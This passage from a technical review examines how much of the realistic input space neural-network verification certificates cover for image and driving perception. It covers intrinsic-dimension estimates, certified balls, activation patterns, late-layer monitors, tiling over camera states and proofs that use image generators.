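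Either the generator ignores most of its extra inputs, or the method cannot detect more than about 30 dimensions from 10,000 images. A test with noise suggests the problem is the method. When Pope and colleagues added noise with 2,560 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10, the estimate rose only to between 136 and 197. The number of images needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so a small collection lowers the estimate. The ImageNet figures are therefore best read as lower limits.

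Their other three methods gave widely different estimates. For CIFAR-10, they gave 7, 11 and 96, while the neighbour method with m = 5 gave 21. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight methods on pictures of the handwritten digit 1, with results from 7.9 to 84.7. On 698 pictures of a sculpted face, the results ranged from 3.5 to 25.7, though the answer should be 3 because only the lighting and two camera angles varied.

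A newer approach uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, prove that, very close to the manifold, the model's correction points straight back at it. They add a little noise to one image many times, collect the corrections and count the independent directions these span. This count is the codimension, and subtracting it from d gives k. On artificial pictures with a true dimension of 100, the method gave 98 and 100, while the neighbour method gave between 34 and 40. On handwritten digits, it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, compared with a neighbour estimate of 13 to 14 for the whole collection. As a check, they trained networks to compress the digits into fewer numbers and restore them, and the restoration error stopped falling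 much at about the same dimension.

In *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) found that their diffusion estimates for natural images changed with the network's architecture. They recommend using the estimates to rank images by complexity.

For driving images, Rahane and Subramanian (2020) applied the neighbour method to four public collections in *Measures of Complexity for Large Scale Image Datasets*. The estimates for Cityscapes, IDD and BDD, which consist of views from a car, lie between 11.4 and 13.7. The estimate for Vistas, which also contains phone pictures, is 30.1, with a high variance.

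A dimension of 12 seems too low for road scenes with traffic. Each other vehicle adds at least three dimensions (distance, sideways position and heading), so five vehicles add at least 15, before counting road shape, weather or colour. An empty test track might well have fewer than 12.

Chawda, Vierling and Berns (2022), in *Dimensionality of data sets in object detection networks*, found a much higher value in KITTI, another driving dataset. They measured an object detector's internal signals instead of the pixels, and estimated about 84 dimensions at an early layer. Such layers cannot raise the dimension of their input, by an argument that Pope and colleagues apply to image generators. If 84 were right, the KITTI images themselves would therefore have at least 84 dimensions. But the estimate is unreliable. It rests on 400 images, and it rose to about 187 when they shifted each image up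 or down by a random amount, which can add at most one true dimension.

The example's flat manifold shows what this disagreement means for coverage. Each row below keeps the side length of 1, the radius of 0.5 and the 3,072 coordinates, and changes only k:

| k | Where the value comes from | Balls on the grid | Largest share of the tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | views from a car, Rahane and Subramanian | 3 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
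| 20 | one class of small photographs, Salvatore and colleagues | 1 × 10¹³ | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 30 | Vistas, Rahane and Subramanian | 1 × 10²² | 7 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 84 | early detector layer, Chawda and colleagues | 7 × 10⁸⁰ | 7 × 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| 152 | handwritten digit 9, Stanczuk and colleagues | 7 × 10¹⁶⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁴ |

Three million proofs is a large but conceivable project, while the number in the third row is infeasible. Some published estimates for driving images imply a feasible number of proofs and others an infeasible one, so they don't show whether anyone could cover the manifold with balls.

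### Objections to the manifold picture

Nobody has observed the manifold itself, only finite sets of images. A single smooth curve can pass through every point in such a set, so the images alone are compatible with any dimension from 1 upwards. Estimators get a definite dimension by making assumptions, such as that images are spread evenly around each point. *Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) tries to replace such assumptions with guarantees that hold under stated conditions. In a simulated check on the surface of a ball in eight dimensions, all 200 bounds computed from finite observations were too loose to be informative.

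Recorded images can only approximately lie on a low-dimensional manifold, because camera noise affects every pixel value and so spreads the images in all d directions at small enough scales. A manifold of dimension 12 or 150 can describe them only at distances larger than the noise. The dimension may also depend on resolution. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), shrinking the images lowered the estimated dimension of some collections, though less than it lowered the number of pixels.

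Curvature is a more specific problem, because Theorem 5 requires the radius to stay below the distance to the medial axis. When the sharp edge of a lane marking moves sideways across the picture, it brightens one column of pixels in proportion to the distance moved, then starts on the next column once the first is fully bright. In pixel space, the image moves in a straight line and turns 90 degrees each time the edge finishes crossing a pixel. The medial axis touches the path at each corner, so the condition fails for every positive radius. Lens blur rounds the corners, which allows some positive radius, but nobody has measured how large it is for road images. Even where the condition holds, the tube around a saddle-shaped manifold is slightly smaller than the proof's sum of discs, though the difference is minor as long as the codimension is much larger than k².

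Realistic images may also form several separate pieces. Kamkari and colleagues model a collection this way, with a different dimension for each piece. Theorem 5 still holds for separate pieces of equal dimension, provided the radius is at most half the gap between them. Pieces of different dimension need separate calculations, and those with the most dimensions account for most of the computation. If images of an empty road have k = 5 and images of dense traffic have k = 50, any computationally feasible set of balls will cover the empty road far better than the traffic.

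The bound on the tube still holds in a weaker form despite most of this, because the tube around all realistic images is at least as large as the tube around any part of them. Theorem 5 can therefore be applied to a single well-behaved piece of dimension k, with V as the volume of that piece and N as the total number of balls. But a figure such as 10⁻²⁰ still comes from an idealised calculation and should never be reported as a measured coverage of road images.

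A ball of radius r cannot contain two images that are more than 2r apart, so covering n images that are all more than 2r from one another takes at least n balls, whether or not the realistic images form a manifold. This limit is severe for lane markings. Suppose a marking has brightness 0.8 and the asphalt 0.3. Moving the marking sideways by one pixel changes some values by 0.5, while two images in the same maximum-change ball of radius 8/255 can differ by at most 0.063 in any value. Covering that one pixel of movement therefore takes eight balls, even if nothing else in the scene changes.

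## How often a new image falls inside a region certified earlier

The ball counts above depend on an intrinsic dimension that nobody has measured reliably for road images. A more direct test is to certify regions around one set of images, take new images from the same source, and count how many land inside. The domain is then whatever the source produces, with each image weighted by its probability of appearing. The resulting share holds only for that source, so a share measured on images of a dry motorway in July may not hold for the same motorway in November.

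### A second photograph of the same scene

The new image with the best chance is a second photograph of the same scene. Suppose a camera car is parked, nothing in view moves and the light stays constant, so the two photographs differ only in camera noise. Assume that each of the 3,072 values carries independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and ignore rounding. Both photographs are noisy, so the difference between them at any one value has standard deviation √2·σ. If a verifier has certified a maximum-change ball of radius 8/255 around the first photograph, the second lies inside only if all 3,072 differences stay within 8/255:

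P(inside) = [2Φ(8 / (255·√2·σ)) − 1]^3072

With σ = 1/255, the limit is 5.7 standard deviations away, and at least one value crosses it in about one in 21,000 pairs of photographs. With σ = 5/255, the limit is 1.13 standard deviations away. Each value then stays within the limit with probability 0.742, so the probability that all 3,072 do is 0.742³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻³⁹⁸.

| Noise σ, in brightness steps of 1/255 | Chance of landing inside, 3,072 values | Chance of landing inside, 7,056 values |
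|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 99.99% |
| 1.5 | 61% | 32% |
| 2 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 5 | 10⁻³⁹⁸ | 10⁻⁹¹⁴ |

The chance that a new image falls inside the certified region drops from near certainty to almost zero between one and two brightness steps. The last column uses the size of the simulated lane-keeping crop. Larger images are harder to fit inside the region because a single value outside the limit is enough to fail the test. Real camera noise varies with brightness and is less regular than the noise modelled here, so the figures are only illustrative.

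The certificate doesn't cover the noisier photograph, although the network may still steer well on it. For the second photograph to fall inside the certified region 99% of the time at σ = 5/255, the certified radius would have to be about 33/255, or 0.13.

### Balls around training images of handwritten digits

Real differences between images, such as a shifted line, are much larger than noise. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), Geng, Le and colleagues measured the maximum-change distance between every two images of the same digit in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. For every digit, even the closest pair was much farther apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. They therefore estimated that 0% of test images fall inside certified balls around the training images. In their 2024 work on minimal specifications, Geng and colleagues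 repeated the count with a radius of 0.2 and again found no test image inside any ball.

The reason is the same as for lane markings. Shifting a pen stroke by one pixel turns some pixel from nearly white to nearly black, so two versions of the digit 1 that a reader would call identical can be almost 1 apart, where 1 is the largest possible distance.

Enlarging the radius until the balls reach the test images doesn't work, partly because two certified balls cannot share an image if their centres need clearly different answers, as with the left-hand and right-hand bends earlier. Under the maximum-change distance, two balls of radius r overlap when their centres are within 2r of each other, because the image halfway between the centres lies in both. The radius must therefore stay below half the distance to the nearest image with a different answer. No two images are more than 1 apart, so if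 all balls have the same radius, it must be below 0.5. A test image more than 0.5 from every training image lies outside every ball, however good the network is.

In practice, networks fail long before this limit. Geng and colleagues show a training image of a 1 and an altered copy, 0.2 away, that the network misclassifies as an 8. Their test image is much farther from that training image than the altered copy is, even though no other training image is closer to the test image. A ball around the training image large enough to contain the test image would also contain the altered copy, so no verifier could certify it.

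In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues ran a leading verifier on three networks from the competition. On the network with four layers of 256 neurons, the verifier certified 518 of 926 images at a radius of 0.03, but only 160 at 0.05, where it left another 182 undecided.

Some of these failures are arguably not errors, because the altered image looks like another digit. Afzal and colleagues estimated how common this is by taking a vote among nine other classifiers and accepting every label that at least three of them chose. They also checked one network's counterexamples by hand and judged the new label reasonable in 79 of 695, or 11% (the paper prints 12.86%). They then relaxed the property to allow any label the vote had accepted for the original image. At a radius of 0.05, this raised the certified share for the four-layer network only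 from 17% to 18%. Ambiguous handwriting therefore explains little of the loss, and most of these balls are small because the network is fragile.

### Activation patterns

Geng and colleagues responded by describing the region in terms of the network's neurons. Each neuron in their networks is off and outputs zero when its weighted input is negative or zero. When the input is positive, the neuron is on and outputs it unchanged. Images of the same digit tend to switch many of the same neurons on and off, even when their pixels differ greatly.

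An activation pattern lists some neurons that must be on and some that must be off, and leaves the rest free. Its region is the set of inputs that produce those states. In a small example from the 2022 paper, a network with six neurons classifies points on a plane. Eight of the ten points in one class produce the states (on, off, off, on, off, on), and the other two produce (on, on, off, on, off, on). The pattern for that class therefore leaves the second neuron free and fixes the other five. If a pattern fixes every neuron, its region is a single flat-sided piece of input space on which the network is a linear function. Each free neuron can add more pieces, so the region can become large and irregular.

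The mining procedure passes all training images of one digit through the network and counts how often each neuron is on. A neuron enters the pattern as "on" if it is on for at least a share δ of the images, and as "off" if it is on for at most 1 − δ of them. Geng and colleagues call δ the relaxing factor. Lowering it adds neurons to the pattern, and these extra conditions make the region smaller.

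A verifier can then use the pattern as its input set instead of a ball around a reference image. It checks that every input in the pixel cube that follows the pattern for digit 1 gets a higher score for 1 than for any other digit. The fixed neurons make this easier, because a neuron with a known state can be written as a linear equation. At δ = 0.99, the pattern for digit 1 fixes 745 of the network's 1,024 neurons, leaving 279 for which the verifier may have to check both states.

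Geng and colleagues proved this property for digit 1 at δ = 0.99. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 follow the pattern, which is 84%. The abstract of the 2022 paper presents this as 84% of the data on MNIST, but it is the figure for one digit, and the highest of the ten. The table adds up their counts for all digits:

| δ | Test images of digit 1 that follow its pattern | All test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
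|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 of 1,135 (99%) | 9,749 of 10,000 (97%) | 208 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 7,815 (78%) | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 2,924 (29%) | 1 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 778 (8%) | 0 |

The first row would have the best coverage, but the verifier found inputs that follow the pattern for digit 1 and get another label. Geng and colleagues could also construct an input that follows the patterns of any two digits at δ = 1.00. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no such input exists for any pair. Regions further down the table are easier to verify but contain fewer new images.

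The share falls quickly because an image must satisfy every condition. Each of the 745 neurons may depart from the pattern on up to 1% of the training images. If every neuron did so on 1% of the images, independently of the others, fewer than one image in a thousand would follow the whole pattern. The actual share is 84%, so the exceptions are either fewer or mostly occur on the same unusual images.

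A pattern can also be combined with a ball, so that the proof covers only inputs in both. Geng and colleagues took seven digit images from the competition for which counterexamples were known. With the pattern at δ = 0.99 added, the verifier proved all seven at a radius of 0.05 and six at 0.3. Adding the pattern removes the known counterexamples from the region, but each region is still built around one image.

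The combination was also tested on a network for small colour photographs, where no pattern exists at δ = 1.00. At δ = 0.90 and a radius of 0.12, the verifier proved three of seven cases, each against only one wrong class. These results don't measure the share of new photographs that fall inside a certified region.

### Patterns with fewer conditions

Many of the fixed neurons are unnecessary for the proof. Geng and colleagues (2024) start with the mined pattern, free one neuron at a time, and use the verifier to check whether the property still holds. If it does, the neuron stays free; otherwise it goes back into the pattern. After one pass through all the neurons, no single remaining condition can be dropped without losing the proof. The result depends on the order of the neurons, so it is not necessarily the smallest possible pattern.

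| Digit | Neurons fixed, before and after | Test images covered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 → 480 | 72% → 99% |
| 1 | 745 → 491 | 70% → 99% |
| 4 | 712 → 506 | 75% → 97% |

The procedure needed between 712 and 751 calls to the verifier per digit, with up to five minutes for each. A faster version, which frees random groups of neurons together, needed 25 to 33 calls and covered about 93% of the test images.

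The starting figure for digit 1 is 70%, but the 2022 paper reports 84% for what should be the same pattern on the same competition network, so both figures are uncertain by more than the sampling error. Geng and colleagues also accept a pattern as valid when the proof covers only the part inside a ball, so the 99% is the share of images in a certified region only if the proof covers the entire pattern.

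They fitted a box into each region and estimated that the minimal regions have between 10⁶ and 10⁹ times the volume of the original ones. For digit 0, the factor is 10⁸, which over 784 pixels makes the box only about 2.4% wider in each direction. This widening raised the share of test images inside the regions by 27 percentage points.

In the ACAS Xu encounter mentioned earlier, where the inputs are physical quantities, the same method covered more of the weak-left region than balls did. A pattern shared by the three reference points covered 10.61%, compared with 4.23% for the balls. A pattern mined from the whole region covered 26.36%, and freeing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32.43%. About two thirds of the region remained uncovered, even though the search could use all of it. The network's own advice defines the region, so these percentages do not show whether a weak left turn is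 correct.

Verifiers still cannot handle larger networks. Geng and colleagues mined patterns from 8,192 neurons in VGG-19, an older network for classifying photographs. Each pattern covered about 40% of its class's training images on average, but the patterns are unproved because no verifier worked on a network that large.

### Verifying a driving network from a late layer

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, applied a related idea to a network developed by Audi. The network takes a camera image and computes the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face there. The researchers wanted to prove, for example, that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

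Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network, called a characterizer, to recognise this condition from the signals in a layer near the output of the main network. The verifier analyses only the characterizer and the part of the main network after that layer, so the number of pixels does not matter. It searches for signal values at which the characterizer detects a right-hand bend and the main network steers far left. If there are none, the property holds for every image that produces signals in the searched set.

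A proof covers only the set of inputs that the verifier searches. When Cheng and colleagues searched all possible pixel values, the verifier always found counterexamples, but experts rejected them because they looked so unlike anything a camera would record. Some had no texture at all. Cheng and colleagues then narrowed the set by recording the smallest and largest value of each late-layer neuron over the training images. These ranges were too loose for some proofs, so they also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. The training images came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, in different weather and lanes.

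The proof holds only if the late-layer signals lie within the recorded ranges, so a monitor in the car must check this for every new image and raise a warning if they don't. The share of new images that pass this check is the coverage of the certified region. Cheng and colleagues don't report it, but a simple argument gives a lower limit. If n training images and the new image are independent draws from the same source, the new one falls outside the recorded range of a given quantity with a probability of at most 2/(n + 1). For m monitored quantities, the chance of a warning is at most 2m/(n + 1). With 100 neurons, 99 neighbouring differences and 10,000 images, this is about 4%, so coverage is at least about 96%. However, consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames count for far fewer than 10,000 independent images. The limit also doesn't apply to images from a different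 road, because they don't come from the same source.

The characterizer can also be wrong, which adds a second condition. Let γ be the probability that a new image shows a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses it. The proof does not cover such images, so the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. Cheng and colleagues add that this requires the network to behave safely on the training images that the characterizer missed. The monitor does not detect these errors, because a missed bend can produce ordinary signals.

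Under these conditions, they proved that the network does not steer far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it does not steer straight ahead there, which is the more likely mistake, and they suspect that the network is the reason. The characterizer did little better than chance at recognising traffic in the neighbouring lane. They attribute this to the late layers having already discarded information that the output doesn't need. A region defined at a late layer can therefore express only conditions that the network still represents there.

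### What else the regions contain

Regions defined by neurons contain many inputs that no camera would record. The pattern for digit 1 contains every point of the pixel cube that produces the right neuron states, whether or not it looks like a digit. Cheng and colleagues' ranges also include such inputs, since an image of random static would pass the monitor if its late-layer signals fell within those ranges. Salvatore and colleagues turned static into images that classifiers labeled confidently, which suggests that such inputs are plentiful, though their experiments did not test these regions.

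The proof for an activation pattern of the digit 1 guarantees that the network labels every input that follows the pattern a 1, but not that every such input shows a 1. At δ = 0.99, 24 test images follow the pattern of a digit other than their own label, and wherever the property for that pattern holds, the network must contradict the label. Some of these labels may be wrong. Geng and colleagues print several test images that follow another digit's pattern and look more like that digit to a human reader. They describe the verified pattern as a candidate definition of the digit 1 that a machine can check, but it is better described as a definition of some of the inputs this network labels 1.

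A high share of covered images can also be easy to obtain. For example, if the region is the set of all inputs that the network labels as 1, the proof that they all get this label is trivial, yet the region contains every test image of a 1 that the network gets right. Mined patterns are less circular because their conditions come from training images and involve all the layers, but conditions on neurons close to the output bring a region closer to the trivial case. The share of new images covered therefore has to be interpreted together with what the proof rules out. Cheng and colleagues' proof rules out a specific dangerous command, so it is not trivial even though it starts at a late layer.

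A pattern also gives no margin around the images it covers. An image at the center of a certified ball can change by the radius in any direction, but an image that follows a pattern may leave the region if one of 745 neurons switches. An attacker can push a covered image out of the region, where no proof applies, though a monitor would notice this. For VGG-19, Geng and colleagues attacked covered images, generating 100 misclassified versions of each, and none matched the pattern of the original class. But the attacks did not try to preserve the pattern, and the pattern was unproved, so an attack designed to preserve it might succeed. A monitor based on the mined pattern for digit 1 would also reject 16% of normal test images.

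### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that the verifier certifies at a given radius. It estimates how often a new image could get a certificate of its own if someone ran the verifier on it, not how often a new image lies in a ball certified earlier. For the four-layer competition network, Afzal and colleagues could certify 17% of their images at a radius of 0.05, but none of the test images lies within 0.05 of a training image.

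To use the 17%, a car would have to run the verifier on every camera frame. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, an ordinary binary search for the largest certifiable radius around an image of a handwritten digit took an average of 2.8 hours of processor time. Checking a single radius is much quicker, but verification experiments still commonly allow minutes per image, and a camera delivers many frames a second. A certificate also would not show that the steering command is right.

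Certified accuracy is useful for comparing networks and estimating how a verifier would do on more images from the same source. The standard error of the estimate is about 1.2 percentage points for a certified accuracy of 17% on 926 images, and 5 points for one near 50% on 100 images.

The variation between networks can be far larger than that. Le and Cao trained ten networks to classify digits, changing only the training seed, and the certified share differed by 83 points between the best and worst networks. The share also depends heavily on the radius. The average fell from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, and the standard deviation between seeds was at least 20 points at both. They repeated the experiment with networks that detected frost in images of the surface of Mars. The standard deviation of the certified share was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, compared with 0.198 points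 for ordinary accuracy.

Le and Cao object that training several networks and keeping the one that verifies best amounts to tuning the network on the test images. They split their 100 images into halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.966 for the digits but fell as low as 0.311 for the Mars images. With 50 images per half, each image counts for two percentage points, and the Mars networks differed by only about six, so much of the weak correlation may come from the small halves. The proofs remain valid for whichever network one keeps, but estimating its certified accuracy requires a new set of images.

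The certifiable radius also varies between images. Bosman and colleagues computed it for up to 100 training and 100 test images on each of twelve digit networks. At a radius of 0.012, one network had certificates for 100% of its correctly labelled training images and another for 93%. At 0.04, the first had certificates for 49% and the second for 66%. A ranking of networks by certified accuracy may therefore hold only at the chosen radius.

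Bosman and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the radii for training images and those for test images, which supports using one sample to predict another from the same source. For eleven of the twelve networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. They suggest using this distribution to predict the robustness of unseen images without verifying many of them. However, about 100 images per network are too few to give strong evidence about the distribution of very small radii, which matter most for safety. The radii for most of the networks they trained on attacked images did not follow a log-normal distribution. For small photographs and German traffic signs, the verifier often ran out of time, so the measured radii were less precise.

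Which images are fragile depends partly on the network. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by radius and compared the rankings between pairs of networks. The average correlation was 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, and for one pair it was as low as 0.13. A list of road images that one network handles robustly therefore only weakly predicts which images another network will handle robustly.

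### Extending local checks to an input distribution

Methods published in 2024 and 2025 try to turn checks on single images into a statement about everything a source produces. Requiring robustness at every possible input would force the network to give the same answer everywhere, so these methods require it only where the network is confident. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) describes several formal methods from 2024 that prove this with certainty, but only for networks with a few hundred parameters. The paper's own method draws independent images from the source, runs a local check on each, and records the certifiable radius and the network's confidence. Suppose every sampled image with a confidence of at least κ has a radius of at least ρ. Then, if the sample is large enough, a new image with confidence κ or more has a radius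 below ρ with a probability of less than ε/p, where p is a lower limit on the share of images that are this confident. This holds for all values of ρ, and for all values of κ that enough sampled images reach, with a chosen overall certainty such as 99%. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network. By the paper's formula, ε = 0.01 takes about 7,000 images at 99% certainty. If only a tenth of images are confident, this limits the probability to 10%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 85,000 images. The local check can be a verifier or an attack, but an attack gives a weaker guarantee because it can miss counterexamples. As with certified accuracy, the result concerns the certificates that new images could get, and it holds only for the source that supplied the sample.

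## Certifying ranges of road position through a camera model or an image generator

Engineers can specify the range of positions a car may take on a road, even though they cannot list every image its camera may record there. Two numbers describe a position well enough for lane keeping. The lateral offset is the sideways distance from a line on the road, and the heading is the angle between the car and the road. A domain of all offsets within 2 m and all headings within 60 degrees is a rectangle, so any part of it has a definite area.

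The network still receives pixels, so a proof about positions needs a map g that turns a state (one set of values for the physical quantities) into the image the camera would record in that state. The verifier must show that, for every state s in a stated range, the network's output f(g(s)) stays within a tolerance of the right answer. The states act as coordinates on the data manifold, and a range of states corresponds to a patch of it. The map can be a formula for an idealised camera or a second neural network trained to generate the images. Either way, the proof covers only images that g produces, so a proof that covers 100% of positions may not cover any photograph from a real car.

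### Tiling the positions of a known camera

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, use a formula for the camera. Their algorithm, Tiler, has five steps:

1. Cut the domain of states into small boxes, the tiles, that together fill it.
2. For each tile, find the smallest and largest true value, l and u, of the quantity that the network should estimate.
3. For every pixel, compute the range of values it can take anywhere in the tile. These ranges form a box in pixel space that contains every image from the tile.
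4. Run a verifier on that box to get a range, l′ to u′, that must contain the network's output.
5. Take the larger of u′ − l and u − l′ as the tile's error bound.

The largest error bound over all tiles holds for every image the domain can produce. Suppose a tile covers offsets from 1.0 to 1.1 and the verifier finds outputs between 0.7 and 1.3. The tile's error bound is the larger of 1.3 − 1.0 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.4, which is 0.4. Even a perfect network would get a bound of 0.1, because the method compares the whole range of outputs with the whole range of true values.

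Because the state gives the correct answer, the proof covers correctness as well as stability. A network that always places the car 50 cm too far left would get an error bound of at least 50 cm. If two states produce the same image, no network can be correct for both. That image belongs to the tiles of both states, so the largest error bound accounts for this unavoidable error.

Yang and Rinard tested the method on a synthetic scene of a flat, straight road with a centre line, two side lines and a black sky. The camera hangs 20 units above the road, where one unit is roughly 5 cm. Only its offset (up to 40 units either way) and its viewing angle (up to 60 degrees either way) vary. The images are 32 by 32 grey pixels, and each pixel takes the brightness of the single point hit by a ray through its centre. The scene and camera model are simple enough that they can compute the range of every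 pixel over a tile from a few critical positions. The network has two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 neurons, and it estimates the offset and the angle. They trained it on 130,000 images from a slightly wider range of positions.

The pixel boxes follow the scene much more closely than balls do. Ranges have zero width for the half of the pixels that always show sky and for any pixel that shows plain asphalt throughout a tile. At the edge of a side line, brightness rises from 0.3 to 1.0 over 2 units, so a sideways step of 0.1 units changes a pixel there by up to 0.035, or nine of the 255 brightness steps. For distant road, turning the camera has a larger effect than stepping sideways. If the camera looks along the road, the row of pixels just below the horizon shows asphalt 250 units away, where a turn of 0.1 degrees shifts the view by 0.44 units. The step and the turn together can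 change a pixel in that row by about 48 brightness steps. A maximum-change ball that contained such a tile would have to allow a range that wide in all 1,024 pixels.

With tiles of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, the domain has 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles. Each tile required solving four optimisation problems to find the largest and smallest output of each estimate. The run took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or 2.25 processor-seconds per tile.

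| | Offset | Viewing angle |
|---|---|---|
| Proved limit on the error, all states | 12.66 units (63 cm) | 7.13° |
| Largest error found by sampling | 9.12 units (46 cm) | 4.08° |

The true worst error in offset therefore lies between 46 and 63 cm. For comparison, the simulated lane-keeping car of Ghalan and colleagues has 66.8 cm of clearance on either side. The proved limit is much lower for 99% of the states, at 2.65 units (13 cm) or less.

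Tiler gives valid bounds for any scene, not just this one, if it has tiles that fill the domain, correct ranges for the true values, and boxes that contain every image from each tile. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Rendering a few images from a tile and taking the smallest and largest value of each pixel is not enough, because some position between the samples could produce a value outside that range.

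### What 100% means, and the cost of more parameters

Neighbouring tiles share an edge, so they fill the rectangle of states without gaps. Every state in Yang and Rinard's domain has an error bound, so by that measure coverage is 100%.

The coverage figure is informative only with an error tolerance, because even a useless network would get an error bound everywhere. Coverage is 100% for a tolerance of 12.66 units in offset and 99% for 2.65 units. No verifier could reach 100% for a tolerance below 9.12 units, because the sampling found an error that large.

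These shares weight every combination of offset and angle equally, although a car in its lane rarely points 40 degrees away from the road. Angles within 5 degrees of straight ahead make up only 8.3% of the domain. The 99% figure alone doesn't rule out that the worst 1% of states all lie in that band, in which case 12% of the band would have an offset bound above 2.65 units.

Yang and Rinard tried five tile sizes, from 0.05 to 0.8. Smaller tiles gave tighter bounds and raised the share of states with a proved error below 3% of the measurement range. The total time was lowest for tiles of about 0.2. Smaller tiles took longer because there were more of them, and larger tiles took longer because the images in each one switch many more neurons on or off, which makes each optimisation problem much harder.

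Every further parameter multiplies the number of tiles. With 100 steps per parameter, and assuming the same 2.25 processor-seconds per tile, the cost grows like this:

| Parameters | Tiles | Time on 40 processors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 9 minutes |
| 4 | 100 million | 65 days |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 1,800 years |

The times are optimistic. A hundredth of the offset range is 0.8 units, and Yang and Rinard's tiles of that size took longer in total than their 0.2-unit tiles, although there were only one-sixteenth as many, so each large tile took more than 16 times as long as a small one. With about 1,000 steps per parameter, which is closer to their main run, four parameters require a trillion tiles.

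A road scene can easily need more than four parameters. Adding camera height, camera tilt, lane width and curvature would bring the total to six, before any light, weather or traffic. Each combination of road type and other attributes in a domain description would need a separate run. A verifier can save time by starting with large tiles and splitting only those that fail, which helps where the network's error is well within the tolerance. Where the network only just meets the tolerance, the tiles have to be small in every dimension, and their number grows as in the table.

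### Learning the map from images

For scenes without a formula, a second network can learn the map from labelled images. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, applied this to a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marking. Their decoder, the network that draws the images, takes the distance d and the car's yaw angle θ and produces a picture of 16 by 16 pixels. The network under test takes the picture and returns a distance. Joined end to end, the two form one network with two inputs and one output, and the 256 pixels become an inner layer. For each cell of the domain, the solver tries to prove:

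for every (d, θ) in the cell, |network(decoder(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 m

Serrano and colleagues trained both networks on 10,000 images from AirSim, a driving simulator, after cropping the images, converting them to pure black and white, and shrinking them. The domain covers positions from 0.37 to 3 m left of the marking and yaw from −0.03 to 0.17 radians (about −2 to 10 degrees). They divided this domain into 400 cells, each 13 cm by 0.6 degrees.

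In a second experiment, they masked part of the line in about half the training images to imitate worn paint. The state does not include the width of the gap, so the decoder received a latent variable z as an extra input and learned to represent the width with it.

| | Distance and yaw | Distance, yaw and worn paint |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | 0.25 m | 0.5 m |
| Cells | 400 | 242 |
| Proved | 218 (55%) | 89 (37%) |
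| Counterexample found | 56 (14%) | 88 (36%) |
| Undecided | 126 (32%) | 65 (27%) |

In the first experiment, coverage is 55% of the cells, and the property holds in between 55% and 86% of all cells. A single counterexample fails a whole cell, even if the network is right almost everywhere in it, so smaller cells would probably recover some of the lost area. Each counterexample consists of a distance and an angle, so engineers can use it to decide where to collect more training data. The counterexamples cluster close to the marking at negative yaw and near 3 m at positive yaw.

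The percentages make the second experiment look better than it was. The printed domain covers distances from 0.75 to 1 m, with a tolerance of 0.5 m. If both are in metres, a network that always output 0.875 m would pass in every cell.

The 400 cells of the first experiment took 208 hours, an average of about half an hour each, with up to five running at once. Yang and Rinard's method took about two processor-seconds per tile. The machines and cell sizes differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the solver, dReal. It is a general-purpose program that can handle curved neuron functions, which the faster specialised methods of the time often could not.

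### Following the vehicle over time

An error bound for single images doesn't show whether a vehicle stays on the road. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) answered that question for an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading error from 8-by-16-pixel greyscale images taken by a wing camera, and a simple rule turns these estimates into a steering angle.

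Katz and colleagues use the generator from a generative adversarial network. The generator produces images, a second network called the discriminator learns to distinguish them from the training images, and each improves in response to the other. The generator takes four inputs: the offset, the heading error and two latent variables between −1 and 1. The latent variables represent variation in the image that the offset and heading error don't determine, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. Katz and colleagues first trained a large generator, then trained a smaller one that a verifier could analyse, with four layers of 256 neurons, to reproduce the large generator's images.

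The domain covers offsets up to 11 m and headings up to 30 degrees either way, cut into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier bounds the steering angle over all states in the cell and all allowed latent values. The equations of motion then give every cell where the aircraft could be one time step later. Cells more than 10 m from the centre are off the runway and count as failures. The analysis works backwards from these, so a cell also fails if any cell reachable from it fails. An aircraft that starts in one of the remaining cells can never leave the runway. An aircraft that starts in a failed cell on the runway may or may not leave it.

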